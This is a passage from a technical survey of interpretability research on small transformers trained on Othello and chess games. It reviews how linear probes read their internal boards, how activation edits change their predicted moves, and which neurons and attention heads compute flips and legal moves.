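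Repeated edits are less precise than a single edit. Chawla and colleagues, who also edited all eight layers of their networks, note that this has the strongest effect but may intervene more than necessary. It also makes it harder to tell which layers use the board. But the edit after the last layer cannot produce the correct moves on its own, because adding a vector there shifts the move scores in much the same way on every board. Whether D4's colour makes D3 legal depends on D5 and the squares beyond it, so some earlier layer must combine the edited square with the squares around it.

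### Edits at a single layer

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time to find out which layers use the board. They trained an eight-layer network on random games and found independently that a linear probe with relative labels could read its board. The probe's accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth.

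Their method runs the probe backwards. The probe is a linear map $L$ from an activation $z$ to a board $s$. To insert a new board $s'$, they look for an activation $z'$ that satisfies

$$L(z') = s', \qquad \text{so that} \qquad z' = L^{-1}(s')$$

The probe $L$ converts 512 numbers into 192 scores, so many activations correspond to the same board and $L$ has no unique inverse. Hazineh and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second linear map to serve as an inverse.

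They first used this method to make a latent saliency map for a single game, with edits at layer 6. A move's score rose when an edit made it legal and fell when an edit made it illegal. This extends Li and colleagues' maps, which covered only moves the network already favoured.

For a broader test, Hazineh and colleagues stopped a game at a chosen point and considered two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the network on the game with move B, but replaced the activation at one layer with an activation for the board after move A. If the network used the board at that layer, its scores for the following move should resemble those it would have given after A. They measured the resemblance by cosine similarity, averaged it over 50 games, and compared it with the similarity between the unedited scores after A and after B.

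The edit was most effective in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no apparent effect in the last two layers, where the probe was close to its most accurate. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where the network uses the board. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes representing the board in the middle layers and chooses its moves from the information there.

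The attention patterns are some indirect evidence that the model labels the board relative to the player about to move. In layers 3 and 4, nearly all of them focused either on that player's moves or on the opponent's, which would help to build a board with relative labels. In layer 7, only about a fifth did. The evidence is indirect because attention patterns show where a head gets its information but not what it does with it.

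Because the effect was weaker late in the game, Hazineh and colleagues suggested that the network may then rely on surface statistics alone. Their method may explain part of the difference, since Nanda and colleagues could still change late-game predictions by editing every layer. Cosine similarity is also a less direct measure than counting errors, because it compares all the scores at once and does not show how many of the top moves are legal on the edited board.

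Hazineh and colleagues then tested smaller networks. One with a single layer and a single attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network. Yet editing the board representation had no effect on the moves that one-layer networks predicted. A network with four layers and one head responded to edits much like the eight-layer network, so a smaller network can also use its board representation.

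The architecture largely explains the one-layer result. The probe reads the activation after the only layer, and the network then only multiplies that activation by a matrix to get the move scores. Whether D3 is legal depends on a combination of discs, which a weighted sum of separate squares can't capture. The network must therefore identify most legal moves within its single layer, by a method that does not use the finished board. The same reasoning applies to edits after layer 8 of the larger network. These failures show that a network can play mostly legal moves and contain a readable board without using that board to produce the moves. They do not count against the claim that deeper networks use the board in their middle layers.

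### Overwriting the whole board

*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a student report by Baldwin from a research fellowship at the University of Chicago, tests more extreme edits. Baldwin trained a network with Othello-GPT's architecture on 5 million random games. It chose legal moves in 99.8% of positions, and linear probes classified over 97% of squares correctly in layers 5 to 8. In individual examples, he added vectors at a single layer to flip two discs at once or to place discs on empty squares. The network's predictions after these edits were nearly perfect, but he adjusted the strength of the edits by hand.

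An edit to one square can also change others. In one failed edit, Baldwin turned a white disc on A1 black in the network's internal board, which should have left the legal moves unchanged. But the network gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal. The probe showed that the edit had also turned B2 black, and B4 would have been illegal on that board.

The spread follows from the geometry of the probe. Adding $\alpha\, d_{\mathrm{A1}}$ to the activation changes the probe's score for B2 by

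$$\alpha\, w_{\mathrm{B2}} \cdot d_{\mathrm{A1}}$$

where $w_{\mathrm{B2}}$ is the probe's weight vector for that square. The change is zero only if the two vectors are at right angles, and Baldwin found that the vectors for neighbouring squares tended to be similar. He could not tell whether the network itself stores neighbouring squares in overlapping directions or whether the probe had learned from correlations between them in the training games.

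Baldwin's most drastic edit replaces the whole activation. He ran the network on one game, took a board from another game, wrote down the scores that a probe should give for every square, and calculated a new activation from them with the probe's pseudo-inverse $W^{+}$:

$$x' = W^{+} s'$$

The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest of all the activations that fit the desired scores $s'$ equally well. It therefore discards anything in the original activation that the probe does not read. The probe's 192 directions span at most 192 of the 512 dimensions, so the new activation has no component in at least 320 of them.

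Even so, when Baldwin overwrote the activation after layer 4 in one example, the network still gave clearly more probability to moves that were legal on the inserted board than to other moves. Over roughly 28,000 tests, edits at layers 4 and 5 worked best. The board mostly reverted to the real game's after edits at earlier layers, while after edits at later layers the network seemed to lack other information it needed to choose legal moves. These results agree with Hazineh and colleagues' finding that the middle layers matter most, and they suggest that the later layers need little from the latest position's activation apart from the board.

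The number of tests makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Baldwin describes the tests as all combinations of partial sequences from two different games. Two full games give 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of positions, and testing each pair at eight layers gives 27,848 edits. If he reached the total this way, every test came from the same two games, and the results might differ for other games. His error measure, the total probability on illegal moves, also doesn't count legal moves that the network misses, so a network that put all its probability on one legal move would have a perfect score. Baldwin calls the way he chose the target scores, from averages over other positions, probably the least rigorous part of the method.

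He also edited properties other than the board. A linear probe identified which colour was to move with over 99% accuracy, and adding the probe's direction after layer 1 made the network predict moves for the other colour. The later layers then rebuilt much of the board from the new player's viewpoint, but with mistakes. In one example, the network gave two illegal moves as much probability as the legal ones. These edits worked least well in the first few moves of a game.

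Editing playing style failed more clearly. Baldwin trained another network on games in which each player favoured one corner, choosing the legal move closest to it 80% of the time. Probes identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy, compared with 93% on the network trained on unbiased games, where they could only infer it from the discs. This suggests that the new network represented the preference separately from the discs, but Baldwin could not fully reverse the preference by adding the probe's direction. Weak edits at best changed the network's first choice, and strong ones made it give legal and illegal moves similar probabilities. The edits also changed the board that the probes read, probably because players tend to have more discs near their favoured corner, so the directions for preference and board overlap.

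## Probing and editing chess models trained on human games

Nearly all the successful edits described so far used Othello networks trained on random games. Li and colleagues' championship network, trained on expert human games, was less accurate, and even nonlinear probes misread at least 9.4% of its squares. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this network had too few games to learn from. Another possibility was that networks form an accurate internal board only when trained on millions of random games, and little real data is like that. Karvonen tested his explanation on chess because billions of human games are available online.

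### Why chess is a harder test

A chess square has 13 possible contents (six types of piece in two colours, or nothing), compared with three in Othello. Bishops, rooks and queens can move any distance along an open line, so the legality of a move can depend on a piece at the far end of the board. Players also may not make a move that leaves their own king in check. Because people play to win, many legal moves rarely appear in the game records, so a network gets less training on them.

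Karvonen's networks also read each game one character at a time, in a notation called PGN. A game might begin "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", where "Nf3" means a knight moves to f3. Unlike UCI notation, PGN names the type of piece but usually omits its starting square, so a network has to determine which knight can reach f3. The board also has no definite state partway through a move, for example after the "N".

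Chess is easier to track than Othello in one respect. Most moves change only two squares and a piece never changes colour, so the network doesn't have to track long chains of flips.

### Karvonen's networks

Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million Lichess games, about 120 times as many as in the larger of the two championship Othello collections. One network has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. Both have 512-dimensional activations and a 32-character vocabulary, and their only training task was to predict the next character.

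The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. If errors were spread evenly, an error rate of 0.2% per move would produce an illegal move in about one in thirteen 40-turn games. Against the weakest setting of Stockfish, rated at roughly 1300, the smaller network scored 46% and the larger one 64%, counting a draw as half a win.

Karvonen also checked whether the networks were repeating games from memory. In a random sample of 100 games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn (20 moves counting both players). The move sequences after the opening were therefore new to the networks, although some of the board positions may have occurred in training.

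### Linear probes for 13 contents

For each square and layer, Karvonen trained a linear probe with 13 outputs. He used 10,000 games to train the probes and another 10,000 to test them, and the networks had trained on none of these. The best layer of each network gave these results:

| Network | Squares correct, trained | Squares correct, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% |
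| 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% |

The larger network's probes make about one error every four boards, and the smaller network's make slightly more than one every two boards. The random networks score as high as 75% because at least half the squares are always empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game. F1 scores for each type of piece show the effect of training more clearly. They are at least 0.97 for the trained networks and 0.47 to 0.68 for the random ones.

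Squares that are easy to predict do not explain the high accuracy of probes on trained networks. When Karvonen and colleagues excluded empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares, the F1 score of a linear probe on a similar network fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

Probes read the board most accurately at layer 6 of the smaller network, but did not reach comparable accuracy in the larger network until layer 12. Karvonen had expected a network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. In an earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), he suggests that the larger network instead computes many things in parallel. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* has since proposed an algorithm by which a transformer trained on PGN games computes the board.

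### Separate probes for each player's turn

Karvonen trained one set of probes on positions with White to move and another on positions with Black to move. This has the same effect as relative labelling, because when White is always the player to move, "white knight" and "my knight" describe the same piece. The probes therefore don't have to combine a piece's owner with whose turn it is, an exclusive-or that linear probes could not compute in Othello.

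To test whether the separation mattered, Karvonen also trained a linear probe on all turns together, with the labels "white" and "black". It classified only 86% of squares correctly. Even a probe that could not read colour directly would do fairly well, because a piece's square often indicates its colour. For example, most pieces on the first two rows are White's.

The lower score suggests that the chess networks, like Othello-GPT, have no direction for "white" that works on both players' turns. It is weaker evidence for a "mine" direction that works on both, because the two sets of probes could have found unrelated directions. Nanda ruled this out for Othello by directly comparing the probes for odd and even turns. Karvonen guesses that the chess network learns one procedure for choosing moves and uses it for both players.

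Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, divided the data further. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games in UCI notation, and its moves were legal 99.9% of the time. Most of its errors came just after a pawn promotion, and promotions make up only about one token in a thousand. They trained separate probes for White's starting square, White's destination, Black's starting square, Black's destination and promotions. The starting-square and destination probes each cover only one player's turns, so they do not have to distinguish White's turns from Black's either.

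Davis and colleagues' best probes, at layers 7 and 8, classified about 95% of squares correctly, compared with 78% for probes on the network's input embeddings. Karvonen's figure was higher, possibly because Davis and colleagues trained their probes on positions from the ends of games, when the pieces have moved furthest from their starting squares. In a preprint of the same study, they also trained one probe for colour alone and another for type alone. Adding the direction for "white" to the direction for "knight" gave a direction close to the one for "white knight", so the 12 piece directions for a square seem to share colour and type components.

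Davis and colleagues also tested whether different move orders that lead to the same board produce similar activations. From 200,000 sequences, they selected the boards that at least ten sequences reached and measured the cosine similarity between the activations for each board. The similarity exceeded that of random pairs by 0.04 at the input and by 0.70 after the last layer. They conclude that the network represents the board independently of the moves that led to it.

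The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Boards that recur so often probably come from short, common sequences, and sequences that reach the same board tend to contain many of the same moves. Random pairs of sequences share far fewer moves, so some of the similarity could come from the shared moves rather than the shared board. Late layers may also be similar because the same next moves are likely after both sequences.

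### Deleting a piece

Karvonen tested whether his networks use the board by removing a piece from their activations. Removing a piece at random would reveal little, because most of the moves a network was likely to make would still be legal. He therefore removed the piece that the network was about to move:

1. Give the network a game and find its most probable next move, for example White's pawn from c2 to c3.
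2. Remove that pawn from a copy of the true board. This gives the modified board.
3. Take the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" and subtract it from the residual stream, leaving the input text unchanged.
4. Sample five moves from the edited network, choosing each character with the probability that the network gives it.
5. Count how many of the five moves are legal on the modified board.

With $p$ for the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the edit, the third step is

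$$x' = x - \alpha\, p$$

Karvonen made this change at four layers of the smaller network and five of the larger one. Over 5,000 positions, the percentages of legal moves were:

| Network | Legal on the original board | Legal on the modified board |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

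The null baseline is the unedited network's score on the modified board, which is low because that network usually moves the piece that is no longer there. In the larger network, the edit cut the share of illegal moves on the modified board from 59.5% to 8.0%.

### Why deletion is a weaker test than moving or adding a piece

Deleting a piece leaves most of the other pieces' moves unchanged, so a network could pass much of this test if the subtraction only made it less likely to move the pawn on c2, without changing what the other pieces could do. Adding a piece or moving one to a new square is a harder test, because the network must predict moves that were impossible before and avoid moves that the piece now blocks.

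The results on the original board are evidence that the edit does more than stop the network from moving the deleted piece. The larger network's moves were legal 92.0% of the time on the modified board but only 85.4% on the original, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only with the piece removed. Karvonen gives the example of a queen on d3 moving to c2 after the edit has deleted the pawn there. An edit that only stopped the network from moving the pawn would not explain that move.

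Like Baldwin's measure for Othello, the test does not count legal moves that the network fails to predict, so an edited network that always played the same move would get a perfect score as long as that move was legal.

### The remaining 8% of illegal moves

Some of the remaining errors probably come from side effects. After Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probe no longer found a pawn there, but its confidence about White's other pawns also fell. Baldwin found a similar spread between neighbouring squares in Othello. A deletion can also open a line of attack on the player's own king, which makes most moves illegal and requires the network to respond to the new line.

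The strength of the edit also matters. The network kept moving the deleted piece when the edit was too weak, and output random characters when it was too strong. Karvonen tried a range of strengths for every move, and in about 98% of cases at least one of them produced a legal move. This figure is an upper limit, because he chose the strength after checking the result, and repeated attempts raise the chance of succeeding by luck. It does suggest that many of the errors come from using a single fixed strength. In his follow-up post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* (2024), Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether the errors come from a crude edit or from a poor representation of the board.

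Karvonen tried gradient descent and a formula that set the edit's strength for each position, but simple subtraction worked best. Adding the direction for an empty square made the results worse, although in Othello the same kind of edit erased discs almost perfectly.

He also edited the smaller network at one layer at a time, with a larger strength:

| Layer edited | Legal on the modified board |
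|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

This network scored 41.0% with no edit, so edits at the first two layers damaged its play. An edit at the last layer barely helped. If subtracting the direction only lowered the scores for the characters of the original move, the edit should have worked at the last layer too. The edit seems to depend on later layers to turn the changed board into moves, as in Othello.

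### Player skill and random openings

Player skill is another hidden property of human games that helps with prediction. Karvonen trained a linear probe on activations from turns 25 to 35 to tell whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 88.6% on the smaller one, compared with about 70% on random networks. This task is easier than estimating a rating because the two groups are far apart. When Karvonen tried estimating ratings, the average error was 150 points for a trained network and 215 for a random one.

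Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. He added the resulting *skill vector* to the activations at every character to make the network play better, or subtracted it to make the network play worse. He kept the edits small enough that over 98% of moves stayed legal.

The networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish's weakest setting. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves. Stockfish searched less than in the earlier matches, so the unedited networks score slightly higher here:

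| Network and start | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drop after subtraction is weak evidence on its own, because many kinds of damage would make a network lose. The gains are harder to explain as damage, especially the rise from 16.7% to 43.2% after random openings.

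Karvonen suggests that the fall from 69.6% to 16.7% occurs because the network predicts what the players in a game would do next. Players who open with 20 random moves are probably weak, so the network predicts weak moves. The skill probe's output is consistent with this explanation, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as the work of weak players. A network can therefore play badly in an unusual position even if it represents the position well enough to play better. Without the edit, the fall would look like a failure to generalise to unfamiliar positions.

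The skill vector recovered about half of the larger network's lost performance. The rest may reflect a real difficulty with unfamiliar positions, or a better edit might recover it. Random openings can also leave one side ahead, but this should pull the results towards 50%, not down to 17%. Some of the difficulty is probably real, since Walker and Lyons's networks, which had no players to imitate, also did worse on random games.

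Win rates are also an indirect measure of how well a network tracks the board. A more direct test would compare the accuracy of the board probes after normal and random openings.

### Later edits in chess networks

In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) repeated the deletion edit on networks that read UCI notation and studied how its success depends on the edit's strength and the stage of the game. They deleted the piece that a 12-layer network was about to move, at each point in the first 25 moves of 500 games, using 41 strengths from 0 to 2. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as the normalised activation.

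They scored each edit by the *legal move probability mass*, the total probability that the network gives to next tokens that could form part of a legal move on the modified board. With a suitable strength, such as 0.3, this averaged 92% after the first move. The range of strengths that worked was narrow, and its centre at move $x$ was roughly

$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-x}$$

This gives about 0.56 for the first move, 0.39 for the second and 0.30 from the fifth onwards. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that activations hold more detailed information later in a game, so a strong edit is more likely to overwrite something the network uses.

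Their measure is more lenient in one way than that of Karvonen, who checked complete moves. In UCI notation, the next token is usually a single square, and a starting square counts as correct if the piece on it has any legal move.

Davis and colleagues then ran 498,058 edits at a fixed strength of 0.5. On average, the unedited network gave 41.0% of its probability to tokens legal on the modified board, and the edited network gave 88.8%. The second figure is an average probability, not the share of edits that worked, although they describe it as a success rate of 88%. Edits using directions derived from sparse autoencoders barely improved on no edit.

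The control edit added a random vector of the same length as the probe's direction. The network's first choice stayed the same in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% after the probe's edit, so the size of the change alone does not explain the effect. But a random vector in 768 dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction the network uses, so most such vectors should have little effect. Subtracting the direction for a different piece would have been a stricter control, because it would have shown whether the effect was specific to the piece.

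Davis and colleagues report in a preprint that the edits worked best at layers 3 to 7, although the probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8. Hazineh and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in Othello. The least successful edits to Black's pieces were deletions of a queen on White's back row, where Black's pawns promote. The network had already shown difficulty with promotions.

In one example, Davis and colleagues moved pieces instead of only deleting them. After the moves e2e4 d7d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to White's pawn on e4, which can capture the pawn on d5. They added the directions for black pawns on d7 and e5 and subtracted those for d5 and e7. This turns the position into the one after e2e4 e7e5, where the e4 pawn is blocked. The e4 pawn's probability fell to almost nothing, and the d2 pawn's rose to 76%.

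The edit did not subtract the direction for the white pawn, so it could not have worked by deleting the piece that was about to move. The network must have responded to the change in Black's pawns. This is evidence that later layers combine the contents of several squares, and it is better evidence than a deletion would be. But it is a single example, and the edited position is one of the most common in chess.

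Edits to more abstract properties have given less clear results. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) examines pins in a 270-million-parameter network that takes the board itself as input, the type that Mészáros and colleagues tested. A linear probe detected pins much better than several baselines, and changing the activations along the pin direction altered the network's evaluation of positions. But an equally strong edit along the direction for a broader property, a king standing in line with a bishop, rook or queen, had a larger effect, although that direction was nearly at right angles to the pin direction. The network's recommended move also rarely changed.

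The effect on the evaluation was therefore not specific to pins, and a comparison with random vectors alone would not have shown this. Board probes may have a similar problem, since Balogh and Jelasity found only a weak causal link between the board their chess probes decoded and the moves the networks predicted.

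## How Othello models compute the board and choose moves

Edits show that Othello-GPT's predictions depend on the directions that probes find, but not how the network computes the board from a list of moves, or the legal moves from the board. To find out, researchers have traced the contributions of single attention heads and *neurons*, the 2,048 nonlinear units in each MLP layer. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. Its input weights and output vector each have 512 numbers, so researchers can compare them with a probe's directions to see which squares the neuron responds to and which it changes.

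### Why eight layers can't replay a game

Othello-GPT has too few layers to update the board one move at a time, as a conventional program would. In each layer, attention can read only what earlier layers have written, so if each update took one layer, the network could not get past the eighth move.

A reader's comment under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a LessWrong report by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, points out that the network can use only unfinished results from earlier moves, such as guesses that are usually right, to compute the current board. If, for example, the network finishes the board in layer 6, the finished boards for all earlier moves also first appear in layer 6, too late to help with the current one.

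In Othello, a disc belongs to whoever last placed or flipped it. A network that represented which discs each move flipped could therefore determine a disc's owner from the latest move to affect its square, without replaying the game. Othello-GPT represents flips, and linear probes read them better with each layer up to the sixth. Nanda and colleagues had not expected to find flips in a network that can't update a board step by step, and they consider this representation a clue to the rest of the computation.

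The network also uses this information, since subtracting the "flipped" direction for a disc changes the predicted moves. That edit is less reliable than editing the disc's owner directly, so information about the owner probably reaches later layers by other routes.

Working out which discs a move flips requires knowing who owned them beforehand, so flips can't be the whole explanation. The network must estimate at least some flips from incomplete information.

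### Marking the played squares

Finding the empty squares is easier, because every move names the square it fills. The embedding of the latest move identifies that square, and first-layer attention heads copy the same information from earlier moves. For a move $m$, head $h$ writes the vector

$$\mathrm{Played}_h(m) = O_h V_h\,\mathrm{Emb}(m)$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the matrices through which the head reads and writes. This vector points almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction for the same square, so attending to a move marks its square as occupied.

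Nanda and colleagues established this from the network's weights alone. To check it on actual games, they took 4,569 partial games that included a chosen move, such as A4, and replaced that move with another, keeping the games legal. They measured how much each first-layer head changed the probe's probability that A4 was empty. The heads responsible depended on which player had played A4.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note that accompanies the LessWrong report, describes five attention heads that Nanda and colleagues had identified as attending to only one player's moves. One head mainly copies the move from one turn back, and another the move from two turns back. Two more attend to every move an odd number of turns back, and the last attends to every move an even number of turns back.

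Because the players alternate, this division also shows who placed each disc. Moves one, three or five turns before the latest one came from the player about to move, so a head that reads only those moves can mark their discs as "mine", whether that player is Black or White. These labels are a first estimate, since later moves may have flipped some of the discs.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined how such an attention head selects the right moves. They trained a smaller Othello network, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, and used sparse autoencoders to split the output of each attention and MLP layer into features. The vectors that mark a move's place in the list and the features for the colour of the player who made it contributed most to attention in the head they studied.

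The note on blank squares also found that, for each of the 60 playable squares, the first MLP layer has a neuron that is active only when a player has just filled that square. The neuron writes "not empty" for the square, although the embedding already identifies the move. The note suggests that the network may simply have spare capacity.

### Detecting a flip

He and colleagues also traced how their network recognised one flip. The last three moves, by White, Black and White, had formed a line in which White's latest disc enclosed the black one. First-layer attention retrieved the three moves and added which player had made each. The second MLP layer then acted as an AND gate, registering the flip only when all three were present.

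This circuit appears to infer each disc's colour from the player who placed it. That works well for recent moves but could fail if a later move has flipped one of the discs.

In the third layer, attention assembled part of the board from three sources. It copied one white disc from the activation for White's previous move and three black discs from the activation for Black's last move. It added the newly flipped disc from the current activation. One head read information from White's moves and another from Black's. He and colleagues warn that they chose these inputs as examples and don't claim that the network always works this way. The three contributions explain only a small part of the feature's strength, although most of the other contributions have similar meanings.

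In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) looked in Othello-GPT itself for neurons that detect flips. Each of his flip rules specifies a direction, a number of discs to flip, and the disc at the end of the line.

### One neuron's rule

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another note accompanying the LessWrong report, traces one rule in detail. The rule concerns A4, a square on the edge of the board, and B4, C4 and D4, which run in a straight line inwards from it. The central neuron is L1N421, where L1 means the second layer because layers are counted from zero.

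The note begins with the sixth move of one game, just after a player has taken A4. After the first layer, the probe's output for C4 does not clearly favor "mine" or "yours". After the second, it is "yours", which is correct. Most of the change comes from the second MLP layer, where neuron L1N421 is the largest single contributor.

When L1N421 is active, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This makes sense because a player who captures discs along that line by playing A4 owns them when the other player moves next. The neuron is active partly because the first-layer neuron for A4 signals that someone has just played there.

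But a move to A4 may capture discs in another direction and leave this line alone. In 13 of the note's 50 test games, B4 or C4 did not belong to the player who had just taken A4:

- In six games, at least one of B4 and C4 was empty. L1N421 stayed inactive, as it should.
- In the other seven, neither square was empty but at least one belonged to the player about to move. L1N421 was active anyway and pushed the board in the wrong direction.

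L1N421 therefore shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied. It does this regardless of who owns B4 and C4.

The note also explains how the network checks B4:

1. A first-layer neuron, L0N377, tends to become active when a player takes A4, and it blocks L1N421.
2. If B4 appears earlier in the game, three first-layer attention heads carry that information to the position of A4 and keep L0N377 inactive.
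3. L1N421 is then free to respond.

There is probably a similar mechanism for C4, but the note does not trace it.

In the seven games where the rule gave the wrong answer, later layers corrected the affected squares by the fifth layer. In the original example, neuron L1N421 accounts for only about 37% of the change in C4, and about 60% of the neuron's activity comes from A4 having just been played. The traced path therefore explains about 22% of the change. Two other neurons that make similar shifts contribute much of the rest.

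Lin and colleagues suggest that the network computes the whole board by adding up many such rules. They point out that the probe's reading of a square often moves back and forth during the first five layers, as it would if rules that are usually but not always right were correcting each other. But they read every layer with a probe trained on a late one, so some of this movement may come from the probe.

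### Neurons that recognise legal moves

Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal. Each is a line of opposing discs between the move's square and one of the player's own discs, and the patterns differ in starting square, direction and length. The researchers then looked for neurons that were active whenever the board contained any of a small set of patterns that make the same move legal. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons matched their sets with an F1 score above 0.99.

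Neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of all patterns at that standard, and 90.6% at an F1 score above 0.9. These figures may understate the coverage, because the total of 1,036 patterns includes 76 for moves to the four centre squares, which are never empty. If Lin and colleagues used that total as the denominator, the neurons cover about 81% and 98% of the patterns that can occur.

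Switching off a single pattern neuron in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the neuron's own move by 1.5 percentage points on average and hardly changed any other move. In the eighth layer, switching off such a neuron raised the probability of its move by about 15 points. Lin and colleagues suspect that the eighth-layer neurons help even out the predictions, because training on random games rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves. This evening out would be useful when a move is legal along several lines and several neurons promote it at once.

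Some neurons, called "clock neurons", respond mainly to the move number and not to the board. They may help the network predict, for example, that corner moves are unlikely early in the game.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh and colleagues automated the search. For each neuron, they used data from 6,000 games to train a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activity from the true position. The questions could cover the content of any square, the latest move, and which discs that move had flipped, with at most four questions on any path through the tree. The researchers then turned each path that led to high activity into a rule. For example, a rule might require that C1 is empty, D2 holds an opponent's disc and E3 holds one of the player's own, which makes C1 a legal move along a diagonal.

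In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The remaining neurons may follow rules that need more than four questions, or they may work only in groups.

Singh and colleagues next replaced each well-explained neuron with its tree, layer by layer. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its performance fell sharply when they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. So the trees capture much of what these neurons contribute. But the trees received the true board as input, so this test bypasses any mistakes in the network's internal representation of the board.

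A more specific test switched off the neurons for one line of three squares that makes a move legal. The researchers compared positions where the move was legal along that line with positions where it was legal along a different one. The table shows how often the move's probability fell below a given fraction of its original value:

| Probability fell below | All 60 squares: targeted line | All 60 squares: other line | 48 outer squares: targeted line | 48 outer squares: other line |
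|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of original | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| 5% of original | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% of original | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

According to the abstract, the effect is about five to ten times stronger for the targeted line. That roughly fits the 48 outer squares, but the ratio is only three to four over all 60 squares. Singh and colleagues left out the 12 squares around the centre after finding weaker results there. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, so other neurons must also support it.

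### Legal moves before the full board

If the network always computed the board first and then read the legal moves from it, the board should be ready in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding two layers for each position:

- the earliest layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly
- the earliest layer at which the $N$ highest-scoring moves were all legal, where $N$ is the number of legal moves

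The matrix that the network normally uses only after its last layer can also be applied after earlier layers to get move scores. When this was done, the top-scoring move was illegal 21.5% of the time after the first layer, 4.9% after the fifth and 0.1% after the eighth, so the network comes to favor legal moves gradually across its layers.

In the first half of the game, the network usually computed the board in an earlier layer than the legal moves. In the first few turns, it sometimes computed both in the first layer, perhaps because it had memorised common openings. From about move 30, it often computed the legal moves before the full board, and this became more common as the game went on.

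This may be partly because getting all 64 squares right is a demanding standard. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test requiring only 90% of the board to be right, and then only the squares that make the legal moves legal. The model still often computed the legal moves before it met these looser standards for the board.

They suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. If five squares are empty and four are legal, a network using only which squares are empty could pick four of them at random and be right one time in five. If all five were legal, it could pick them all and always be right. Othello-GPT has information about which squares are empty after its first attention step, and could combine it with other simple features, such as whether a square is on the edge or has opposing discs around it.

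The network still uses its board representation in the end game. In 1,000 positions after move 30, editing that representation left an average error of 0.112, compared with a null baseline of 1.988. Nanda and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may have several circuits that work in parallel, only some of which need the whole board. Or it may compute a quick initial prediction in the early layers and use the board to refine it later. It is hard to distinguish these explanations with the edits, because adding a direction at every layer also changes the input to the early circuits.

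The probes also become less accurate near the end of the game. The network may not need to compute a precise board when simpler cues are enough, or it may rely on those cues because it can't track the board well after so many flips. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability on illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, so the network's late-game method, whatever it is, is less reliable than its earlier one.

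### Do many local rules count against a board representation?

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that Othello-GPT learned a "bag of independent heuristics", although they can't rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm. They treat this as a claim about how the network computes the board, but it also affects what researchers can conclude from finding a board representation in the network.

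The argument against a board representation is that the network's rules are much narrower than a person's. Someone who knows Othello has one rule for captures and can apply it along any line. The rule in neuron L1N421 applies only to A4 and its neighbours, and Lin and colleagues found that it does not hold elsewhere on the board. It also does not depend on who owns the discs, which is essential to a capture. A network that relies on thousands of such rules may have learned regularities of Othello games without learning how discs flip, and it could fail when several of its rules are wrong at once. Lin and colleagues suggest that this might explain why a network with 25 million parameters still makes occasional errors that a short program would not, but they had not yet examined those errors.

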